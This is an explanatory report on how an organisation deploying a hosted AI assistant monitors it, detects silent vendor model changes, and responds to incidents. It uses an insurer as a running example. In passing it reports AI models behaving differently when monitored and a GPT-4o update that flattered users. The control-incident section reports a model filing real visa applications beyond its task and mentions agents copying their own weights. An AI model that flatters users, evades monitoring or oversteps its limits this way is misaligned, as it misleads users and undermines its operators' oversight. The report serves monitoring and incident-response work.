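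Suppose the grader flags answers that leave out the excess, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If it flags 12% of conversations, the corrected rate is (12 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or about 9.3%. The confidence interval for this rate should include uncertainty from both the labelled sample and the live data. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a weaker grader, about 200 labelled cases were enough for an interval ten percentage points wide. Their method still works when errors are more common in the labelled sample than in live use, if the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same in both.

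The correction is unreliable for the insurer's serious errors, which occur in 0.05% of conversations. A grader with the same accuracy would flag 5.04% of all conversations, and the formula would return the true error rate only if the insurer knew the false-positive rate almost exactly. Estimating the false-positive rate at 4.9% instead of 5% would give about 180 serious errors a month, and estimating it at 5.1% would give a negative number. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take around 180,000 labelled conversations, more than the assistant handles in a month.

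The grader is still useful for finding errors, even if it can't be used to estimate how many there are. It would flag about 5,000 conversations, 40 of them with a serious error, so a reviewer who read a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations would find about eight serious errors. The insurer should also keep reading some conversations that the grader passed, because otherwise the insurer will never discover a type of error that the grader always misses.

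Kim objects to the common practice of checking a grader against human reviewers once and then no longer using them. In Kim's design, the grader scores everything, people score a random sample, and the average difference between the two on that sample corrects the grader's overall average. If the grader's scores account for 70% of the variation in human scores, 65 human reviews and 2,000 automated ones give as precise an estimate as 200 human reviews alone. If the grader's scores are unrelated to the human ones, all 200 human reviews are still needed. The method saves almost no human reviews when errors are rare, because with the sensitivity and false-positive rate above, the grader's flags account for less than 1% of the variation in whether a conversation contains a serious error.

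A good average can also hide poor results for particular customers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that calibration may not protect groups missing from the labelled data, so the insurer's sample should include, for example, people who write in a second language. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of 45 questions for anyone who relies on a grader, including which version of the model does the grading and whether the test included hard cases. The version matters because the grader is usually a vendor's model too, and can change.

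### What monitoring tends to leave out

Almost everything so far concerns whether the answers are right and whether the service is running. Rao and colleagues, whose report carries the number NIST AI 800-4 and appeared in March 2026, divide monitoring into six categories. For the insurer they would look like this:

| Category | What the insurer could check | A difficulty that Rao and colleagues report |
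|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the answers about cover correct? | Good reference answers are scarce |
| Operational | Does the assistant respond, how fast and at what cost? | Logs sit in several separate systems |
| Human factors | Do customers understand the answers, and do they trust them too much? | Deployers know little about who the users are and what they intend |
| Security | Is anyone trying to manipulate the assistant or extract data? | A model may behave differently when it is being monitored |
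| Compliance | Do the answers and the use of data meet the law and the vendor's terms? | Many organisations don't watch for breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Do errors fall more heavily on some groups of customers? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any single case |

An accurate answer can still fail if the customer misunderstands it. The assistant might correctly explain that the policy covers sudden damage but not gradual damage, but word it so that the customer thinks a slow leak counts as sudden. A reviewer who checks only the facts would pass this answer. The insurer could find such failures by phoning a few dozen customers and asking what they thought the answer meant.

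The categories come from three workshops in April and May 2025, which brought together more than 200 people from government, industry and universities, and from a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. The report describes what practitioners and researchers discuss. It doesn't measure how often deployers do each kind of monitoring or test which methods work. Human factors took up a larger share of the discussion in the workshops than in the papers, and the report suggests that research may have neglected the subject. Operational and compliance monitoring got less attention in both.

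One of the main complaints was poor visibility between companies, which the insurer also faces. Privacy promises to customers can stop a company from sharing its logs. The report cites an exercise in which teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. A deployer using a hosted interface would also lack that access. The deployer can have blind spots inside its own organisation too. If a claims handler pastes a customer's contract into a chatbot on a personal account, the conversation never enters the insurer's logs.

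Participants also said that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring. One said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how", and others did not know what to do when they found an anomaly. Rao and colleagues do not try to fill these gaps, so for now a deployer has to write its own plan.

### How many hospitals monitor their AI

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 only 58.1% of surveyed US hospitals that had adopted machine learning monitored their AI after implementation. The figure comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a survey by the American Hospital Association.

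The 58% figure also seems to mean something different from what the review suggests. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief based on the same survey, gives 58% as the share of hospitals that monitored *all or most* of their predictive models. The share rises to 79% when hospitals that monitored only some or a few are included. Another 18% answered "don't know", and about 3% reported no monitoring. The review adds that most hospitals that did monitor lacked continuous detection of drift (a gradual change in the data or in performance), but the article by Huang and colleagues reports nothing about drift detection.

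The higher figure is only mildly reassuring. About half of the hospitals responded, and they described their own practice. A hospital could answer yes whether it had checked a model once after installation or checks it every day. The questions went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, and nearly a fifth answered "don't know", which suggests that in some hospitals nobody is clearly responsible for the task. The figures also cannot be generalized to insurers, banks or town councils, which have different staff and regulators.

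They also concern predictive AI, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of readmission. A hospital can check those estimates a month later against which patients returned. Generative AI has since become more widely used than predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 32% had a chatbot for patients. Of the hospitals with a chatbot, 83% got it entirely from sources other than the company that supplies their electronic records. A chatbot's advice seldom has an outcome as easy to check as a readmission, so these hospitals have to search for failures in much the same way as the insurer.

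## Detecting changes the vendor makes to the model

The insurer's assistant may explain burst pipes well all spring and start leaving out exclusions in June, even though the insurer has changed nothing and the model has the same name. With ordinary software, a customer can compute a file's hash (a short code derived from its contents) and check that it matches the hash of the tested version. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that customers of a hosted model have no such check. The vendor's computers use the model's name to route a request, but the name does not fix everything that shapes the answer.

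### What can change under the same name

At least five kinds of change can alter the answers, and version pinning mainly prevents the first.

| Change | How it happens | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The vendor trains the model further, or points an alias at a newer one | Yes, if the vendor keeps its word |
| Compressed weights | A host stores each weight less precisely to save money (quantization) | Only if the host treats this as a new version |
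| Hidden instructions | The vendor or host adds its own text to the customer's prompt, or edits that text | Only if the vendor's promise covers it |
| Faulty serving software | A bug corrupts the output or sends requests to the wrong servers | No |
| Changed defaults | The vendor changes a setting that the customer never chose, such as how long the model reasons | Not always, so the customer should set every value itself |

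Hidden instructions are easy to miss, but they can increase the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that a host reports for a prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the counts reported by nine hosted copies of open-weight models with the researchers' own counts. Five copies reported extra tokens, which suggests that the host had added text.

Anthropic's documentation rules out updates to the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) quotes this policy but still reports a shift under a pinned Claude model. One component of the bias being studied halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

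*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a starker case with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. The effect under study appeared in a batch of eight runs in May 2026 but in none of the eight runs in June. The paper attributes the difference to an unannounced model update, but a change in the serving software or a safety filter could look the same from outside.

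OpenAI's older interface returns a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names from March to May 2026 and collected 69,600 of these codes. Even the four dated names returned between 37 and 163 different codes each. They conclude that a dated name does not identify a fixed system, which seems right, although OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code means, and two configurations can give the same answers. The code changes too often to be a useful warning that the model has changed.

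### Rerunning the fixed test set

Research on such changes goes back to Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A deployer can do something similar with the fixed test set it built before launch:

1. Run the set several times on the pinned version to establish a normal pass rate, using the same account, platform and settings as the live assistant.
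2. Run it again on a schedule, and whenever the vendor announces a change.
3. Grade the answers as before, and compare the pass rate for each type of question as well as the total.
4. If a rate has fallen by more than chance would explain, read the answers that changed.

Rerunning the same tests regularly can show precisely when a model changed. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave GPT models the same prediction tasks over 18 months. The error jumped within a day, which the paper traced to a change on OpenAI's side on 20 November 2024.

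Chance matters because a model can give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the 2023 comparison, a single version's answers differed from each other 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. Graders' verdicts can also vary. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two pinned Claude models grading other models' answers reversed 3.6% and 5.2% of their verdicts on one benchmark when the researchers ran them again.

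Suppose the insurer's pass rate falls from 95% to 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, each of two independent runs needs

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.925 × 0.075) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 435 prompts.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, the 0.842 corresponds to the 80% chance, and 0.925 is the average of the two pass rates. With 300 prompts per run, the chance of detecting the fall is only about 64%.

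Comparing the two runs prompt by prompt is more efficient because some prompts are hard in both runs, and that difficulty cancels out. If 6% of prompts go from pass to fail and 1% go from fail to pass, about 220 prompts are enough to detect the change.

### Cheaper tests for any change

A public project reran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. An insurer could afford that, but having claims handlers grade hundreds of answers every few hours would cost too much. Several cheaper methods check only whether the model's responses have changed, not whether they are worse.

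One approach is to ask the same short questions many times and compare the spread of answers. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor that works like this:

1. It sends 800 short requests from a fixed list of prompts.
2. It converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers.
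3. It measures the distance between today's answers and the baseline answers to each prompt, and adds up the distances.
4. It pools the two sets of answers and splits them at random many times. If random splits rarely produce such a large total distance, the model has probably changed.

When the team replaced a test model with one from another family or a newer version, changed its serving software, or compressed its weights, the system detected the change at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in temperature. In November 2025, the team monitored several companies hosting the same open-weight model. The system raised an alarm at nearly every check of one host but never for the model's own maker.

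*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses even simpler questions, such as asking the model to pick a number or a colour. Each model tends to favour certain answers. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answer counts with 1,000 stored answers per question. It was designed to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model, but an insurer could use its own stored answers as the reference. The test also reacts to harmless changes. Adding an instruction about answer style triggered an alert in at least 99% of checks on one DeepSeek model, even though the model was the same.

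An organisation that uses a hosted open-weight model can also compare it with a trusted copy that it runs itself. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the host once and to the local copy many times. They use the local copy to score how predictable the words in each answer are, then rank the host's answer among the local ones by score. If the models are the same, the host's answers should be equally likely to land at any rank.

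#### Tracking the probabilities of single tokens

A language model generates one token at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some vendors return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. These values reveal much smaller changes to the model than the text does, because a probability can move from 60% to 58% without changing the chosen token.

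Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output. Identical requests return slightly different probabilities, partly because a server processes them alongside other customers' requests. The method therefore repeats the request and averages the log probability of each token. It then compares two periods with the statistic

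*S* = (1/*k*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two periods and *k* is the number of tokens. Random splits of the pooled data show how large *S* would be by chance. In experiments on small open-weight models, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning.

The team also checked 189 endpoints (specific models at specific hosts) every hour for more than four months in 2025. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. Since published weights do not change, the likely causes are changes to the host's copy, settings or software. The threshold for a suspected change was strict, at 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, but no host confirmed any of the changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the team's questions. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius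 said it makes changes regularly.

The method flagged no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. That test came before Ristea and Mavroudis collected their codes, so the two results don't directly conflict, but they suggest that many configuration changes have little effect on the output.

Most deployers can't use this method, because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned the probabilities. The method could also miss a change that affects only later parts of an answer.

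#### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets similar sensitivity from the text alone. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most probable token. But when two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny variations in the calculation decide between them, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of them.

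To detect changes to the model, the deployer first sends it many random short inputs, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of these inputs as a reference. Later it sends the same inputs again and checks whether the different answers to each still appear.

Three repeats of one prompt would cause a false alarm a quarter of the time, because an unchanged model can give the same answer three times in a row by chance. Ten repeats reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.2%. The researchers instead use five prompts with three repeats each and average the results.

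In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method flagged lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the host Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The researchers chose cheap endpoints, so the trial provides little evidence about the most expensive models. They found nearly tied prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method fails where a vendor hides the start of the model's output.

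| Method | Reported cost | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice questions (Miao and colleagues) | $0.003 to $0.048 per check | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models, when the alternative was a completely different model |
| Token probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | 0.92 |
| Nearly tied answers | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | 0.90 |

For the last two methods, accuracy means the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The cheapest earlier method that came close to 0.90 accuracy using only text cost $67 a year.

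At these prices the insurer could check for changes every hour and run the fixed test set whenever a check raises an alarm. It should still run the test set regularly, because the cheap methods miss some changes.

### Daily tests and false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day, gives about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms will probably ignore the next alarm. The insurer could use a stricter threshold so that the risk of any false alarm in a year is 5%, but detecting the fall from 95% to 90% would then take about 1,200 prompts per run instead of 435.

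Sequential tests solve this by keeping a running total of the evidence, which the insurer can check as often as it likes. Many work like a series of bets that something has changed. Suppose the insurer knows that the normal failure rate is 5% and wants to detect a rise to 10%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and runs prompts picked at random from its test set. It multiplies the stake by 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2 after each failure and by 0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.947 after each pass.

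If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, which is 1, so the bets make no money on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, implies that the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the betting goes on. The insurer can raise the alarm at 20 and have at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole life of the test. If the failure rate has doubled, the stake grows by about 2% per prompt and reaches 20 after roughly 150 prompts, or just over a week at 20 prompts a day.

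That estimate assumes that the betting starts when the change happens. Over a year without changes, fixed bets would lose almost the entire stake, and the test would be very slow to react to a later change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) avoids this by setting the size of each bet from earlier results. Li also tried the common practice of repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level every time a new result arrives. This gave a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

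A change in the grader can also cause an alarm. Li addresses this by keeping a fixed set of items that people have already scored and having the grader rescore them at regular intervals. Changes in the assistant can't affect these old items, so if their scores shift, the grader must have changed. The method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs in which Li replaced one Gemini model with another, and in 110 of the 120 runs in which Li gave the grader stricter instructions.

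### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that ran Claude.

| Began | Fault | Requests affected | Fix began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | 4 September |
| 25 August | A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
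| 25–26 August | A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | 4 September |

Users noticed the problem first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not investigate until late August. On 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic published dates for two of the faults on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and thanked users for their detailed reports. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

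The first fault would have been hard to detect with an insurer's tests. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a run of 435 prompts would have sent three or four to the wrong servers. Even if all of those failed, the pass rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. A check with 15 nearly tied prompts would have had only an 11% chance of sending any to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, about 70 of the 435 prompts would have been misrouted, and the larger test could have detected the fault if about a third of those answers failed.

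The stray characters were much easier to catch. A simple program that looks for unexpected alphabets in live answers could have found them without a test set, and Anthropic has since added such a test to its release process. The faults also varied by platform. The wrong-server fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, and the second fault did not affect outside platforms, so test results from one platform would have been little evidence about another.

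### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The next spring, users complained for about six weeks, by the count in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

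- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It told users about this in the product, and restored the higher default on 7 April after they objected.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
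- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the programming work worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Users again noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The idle-session bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took over a week to find its cause.

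The developer interface was unaffected, so the insurer's customer assistant would have behaved as before, and its tests would have correctly found no change. But if the insurer's programmers used Claude Code, that tool got worse, and tests of the interface would not have detected it. A deployer therefore has to test the product its staff use.

Even then, the test set would have needed the right cases. Tests made of single questions cannot detect a bug that appears only after an hour's pause, so some test conversations should include such a pause. The short-answer instruction lowered the score on one of Anthropic's broader evaluations by 3%. If that means a fall from 95% to 92%, detecting it would take about 1,060 prompts in each of two independent runs.

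### The GPT-4o update that flattered users, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update changed the model's weights, but the model kept its name, as it had through earlier updates. OpenAI did not proactively announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle.

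*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's automated evaluations of a new model looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the flattery clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

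The cheap methods could probably have shown a customer with suitable access to the updated model that something had changed, but not that the model had started to flatter people. A test set of factual questions about insurance could miss the flattery too, because the model might answer correctly until somebody disagreed. The insurer therefore needs test conversations in which the customer disagrees with the model, for example by describing a pipe that has leaked for months and then insisting that it burst last night.

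## Judging a failure and deciding whether to stop, roll back or replace the model

A claims handler at the insurer refuses a claim for damage from a pipe that had leaked for months. The log shows that the assistant told the customer the policy covered the damage. The insurer had moved to a newer version of the model ten days earlier and had found no problem using its fixed test set, which has only a few questions about leaks. Nobody knows yet how many other customers received the same answer.

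In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. It recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before launch, covering what to do with the system in the meantime.

### The first hours

The insurer should take five steps, in this order:

1. Limit the harm. Within minutes, the duty manager stops the assistant from answering questions about leaks and sends those customers to the telephone line.
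2. Preserve the evidence. Within the hour, staff save the records of the conversation and copies of the current prompt, documents and settings. They suspend routine deletion and ask the vendor to keep its own records of the request. They also rerun the failed question 50 times, because the vendor might change something overnight.
3. Grade the severity. Staff search the logs for similar conversations and estimate how far the fault has spread.
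4. Find the cause, or at least the layer of the system where a change makes the fault disappear.
5. Decide what to run until there is a lasting repair, and what has to be true before the assistant answers questions about leaks again.

In this case the search finds 200 conversations about leaks since the new version went live. Four people read them all in half a day and find the same mistake in 30, which works out to three a day since the release. This one fault causes more serious errors than the assistant normally makes in total.

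Limiting the harm can destroy evidence. An engineer who immediately rewrites the system prompt may fix the fault but overwrite the only copy of the faulty wording. Blocking the topic is safer because it leaves the configuration unchanged.

Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, recommends building a containment decision tree in advance. It should cover what the organisation can isolate without breaking the service, and the consequences of doing nothing. In this case, isolating the topic adds about 20 telephone calls a day, which take less than three hours of staff time at eight minutes each. For each day of delay, three more customers receive wrong information.

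Many organisations have not planned how to decide whether to stop, roll back or replace a failing model. An abstract NIST (2026) published for a May workshop warns that organisations deploy AI faster than they update their incident response plans to cover it.

### Grading severity

A severity scale lets the duty manager act without a debate. The insurer could grade each failure on how much it harms one person, whether the insurer can undo that harm, how many people are exposed and how often the fault will recur. The thresholds below are examples, and another organisation would set its own.

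| Level | Harm to one person | People exposed so far | Recurrence if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annoyance or a wasted hour | Fewer than 10 | Less than once a month |
| 2 | A loss the customer can absorb | 10 to 99 | At least once a month |
| 3 | A loss that could put the customer in debt | 100 to 999 | At least once a day |
| 4 | Injury or death | 1,000 or more | At least once an hour |

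The insurer adjusts the harm level for how reversible the mistake is. It lowers the level by one if a message can fully undo the mistake in time, and raises it by one, up to a maximum of 4, if nothing can.

The insurer should look up its response in a grid, with harm on one axis and spread, the higher of the exposure and recurrence levels, on the other. Adding the levels for harm, exposure and recurrence would rank a spelling mistake in every greeting (1 + 4 + 4 = 9) above a fault that could kill one customer a year (4 + 1 + 1 = 6).

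| Adjusted harm | Spread 1 or 2 | Spread 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair in the next routine update | Repair within a week |
| 2 | Repair within a week | Restrict the function within a day |
| 3 | Restrict the function within a day | Stop the function within an hour |
| 4 | Stop the function within an hour | Stop the whole assistant at once |

The leak fault has a harm level of 3, because a customer who believes the policy will pay may order repairs costing thousands. The insurer can phone the 30 customers and warn those who have not spent money yet, but some will already have hired a builder, so the harm is only partly reversible and the level stays at 3. Exposure is level 2 (30 people) and recurrence is level 3 (three a day), which makes the spread 3. The grid's response to these levels is to stop the function within an hour.

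The duty manager had to act before anyone knew these numbers. With one known case and an unknown recurrence rate, it is sensible to assume the higher spread until somebody has read the logs. After the block, recurrence drops to level 1 and spread to level 2, which gives the insurer time to investigate the cause properly.

If the assistant had told a customer it was safe to switch the electricity back on in a flooded kitchen, that single case would be enough to stop the function, even if the customer ignored the advice. The insurer should grade a near miss by the harm that could plausibly have followed, because avoiding harm by luck is not evidence of safety.

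### Finding the cause without the weights

The insurer can't inspect the model's weights, but it can experiment on the system around them:

1. Rebuild the conversation in a test environment from the logged records. Disconnect the claims tool, so that the replays don't open real claims.
2. Send the model the exact conversation up to the question that went wrong. If the replay starts from the beginning, an early answer may come out differently and take the conversation somewhere else.
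3. Replay it 50 times with nothing changed and count the wrong answers.
4. Change one layer, replay the conversation another 50 times, restore the layer and move on to the next.
5. Check any suspicious layer on other conversations that failed in the same way.

The repetition is necessary because the model's answers vary. If the model gets a question wrong 40% of the time, there is about a 22% chance (0.6³) that three replays will all come out right, and an engineer could easily conclude that the fault had gone away. If the model gets the question wrong only 5% of the time, the insurer needs about 60 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

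The results for the leak question might look like this:

| Layer changed | What the insurer does | Wrong answers in 50 replays |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps everything as logged | 20 |
| Model version | Uses the previous version | 1 |
| System prompt | Removes the instruction to keep answers short | 1 |
| Retrieved documents | Pastes in the correct policy wording by hand | 19 |
| Tools | Supplies the customer's contract record directly | 21 |
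| Filter | Switches it off | 20 |

The documents, the contract lookup and the filter do not seem to be the cause. Counts around 20 typically vary by three or four from one set of 50 replays to the next, so 19 and 21 are not meaningfully different from 20.

Changing either the model version or the system prompt removes almost all the errors. The old version worked well with the same instruction, and the new version works well without it, so the combination causes the errors. The new version may follow the instruction more literally and drop the exclusion to save words. These replays can't confirm that guess, but the insurer has two possible repairs whether or not it is right.

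Changing one layer at a time can miss some faults. If last year's policy wording and the short-answer instruction can each cause the same mistake, the mistake may continue when only one is removed, so neither appears to be the cause. When no single change helps, the insurer should try changing two layers together. Testing every combination of five layers would take 32 sets of replays, or 1,600 answers, which is manageable here because a grader only has to check whether each answer mentions the exclusion for gradual damage.

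From such experiments, the insurer can learn which parts of its own system affect the fault, by how much, and whether a workaround is effective. It cannot determine whether the fault lies in the model's weights, the vendor's servers or an instruction the vendor adds to the prompt. If the replays stop failing although the insurer has changed nothing, the vendor may have repaired something, or the fault may have affected only some of its servers. Only the vendor can check its records to see which server and configuration handled the request, trace the behaviour back to training, and find out whether other customers have the same problem.

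Cloud providers and their customers already divide investigations this way. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, providers contribute what they know about causes in the infrastructure, while customers contribute context about their data, applications and users. The insurer's report to the vendor should therefore include the replay counts and request identifiers, which help an engineer more than a screenshot of one bad answer.

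### Ways to stop

Once it knows roughly where the fault lies, the insurer can choose between five measures.

| Measure | When it fits | Cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one function | The fault is confined to a topic or tool that software can recognise | A few customers lose a service | Customers word the question differently and the assistant answers anyway |
| Send cases to staff | Staff know the right answer and have time | 80 staff hours a month for leaks, about 1,300 for all questions about cover | The queue outgrows the staff |
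| Roll back | An earlier version lacks the fault and still runs | Retesting, and the loss of any improvements | The vendor has retired the old version |
| Switch vendor | The fault is in the model and no repair is near | Weeks of testing, new prompts and a new contract | The replacement is untested and has faults of its own |
| Shut down | Someone could be badly hurt, or nobody knows how far the fault extends | 100,000 conversations a month need another route | The fallback exists only on paper |

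The narrowest measure that contains the harm is usually the best. O'Brien and colleagues recommend having a range of measures because a model is hard to restrict when people depend on it, and a smaller, targeted step is easier to take as a precaution. A manager whose only option is to close the whole assistant will probably wait for more evidence. A narrow block still needs checking. For example, a rule that looks for the word "leak" will miss "My ceiling has been damp since March", even though that message is about a leak.

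Sending cases to staff works only while there are enough staff. At eight minutes each, the 600 leak questions a month need about half of one person's time. All of the roughly 10,000 questions about cover would need eight people, and the full 100,000 conversations would need more than 80. Demand also comes in bursts, since a hard frost can break hundreds of pipes in one night. If the insurer reduced its telephone team after the assistant launched, it may have lost this fallback without deciding to. The remaining staff may be out of practice at explaining exclusions.

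Government advice on AI agents is similar. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the National Security Agency and agencies from four other countries (CISA, 2026). As quoted by the technology company TinyFish, it advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. For the insurer, this means paying for more telephone staff than it needs on an ordinary day.

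A rollback can mean restoring an earlier configuration, such as last month's prompt, or returning to an earlier model. The insurer can always restore its own prompts and documents if it archived them. It can return to an earlier hosted model only while the vendor still serves it, which may be a matter of weeks. The old model also brings back its old faults, and a prompt that the insurer has since tuned for the new model may not suit it. The insurer should therefore run the whole fixed test set before the rollback reaches customers, in addition to the questions about leaks. (Rollbacks are also an established repair in aviation, where airlines returned many Airbus A320-family jets to earlier flight-control software in late 2025.)

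Switching vendors takes longest, because the insurer has to adapt its prompts to another model, reconnect its tools and check the new vendor's data terms. It can do much of this in advance by running the fixed test set on one alternative model every few months and keeping a working prompt for it. Without that preparation, the insurer would be replacing a fault it understands with unknown ones. The grader needs a fallback too. If it runs on the same vendor's model, one withdrawal could stop both the assistant and the check on its answers.

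For the leak fault, the insurer would probably keep the topic blocked for a day or two and remove the short-answer instruction. Returning to the old model would also work, but the vendor will eventually retire that version, and the insurer would then face the problem again.

### The federal practices of October 2026

Three US agencies issued advice on such incidents on 16 October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, arranged in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for advanced AI.)

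The practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The document says only that they "may also apply to deployers" of such agents, but the announcement from NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use these systems to adopt them. The document's narrower description fits the contents better, because an insurer, for example, has no use for advice on stopping an agent from copying its own weights.

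The agencies also define another kind of failure, the control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the organisation is affected. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's testing. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August.

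If the assistant opened a claim without the customer consent that the insurer's rules require, that could be a control incident, but a wrong answer about a leaking pipe is not. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection. Those actions can still harm customers, so the insurer can't use the definition as its only test of what to investigate.

Some of the preparation that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend applies directly to the insurer. They recommend setting criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses in advance, running drills, and building a way to block or terminate an agent's activity quickly. They also recommend a policy that matches defined scenarios to intended responses, with automatic enforcement. For example, the insurer could have software block a topic whenever three confirmed errors about it arrive in a day. But the insurer has to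 write its own severity scale, because the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work.

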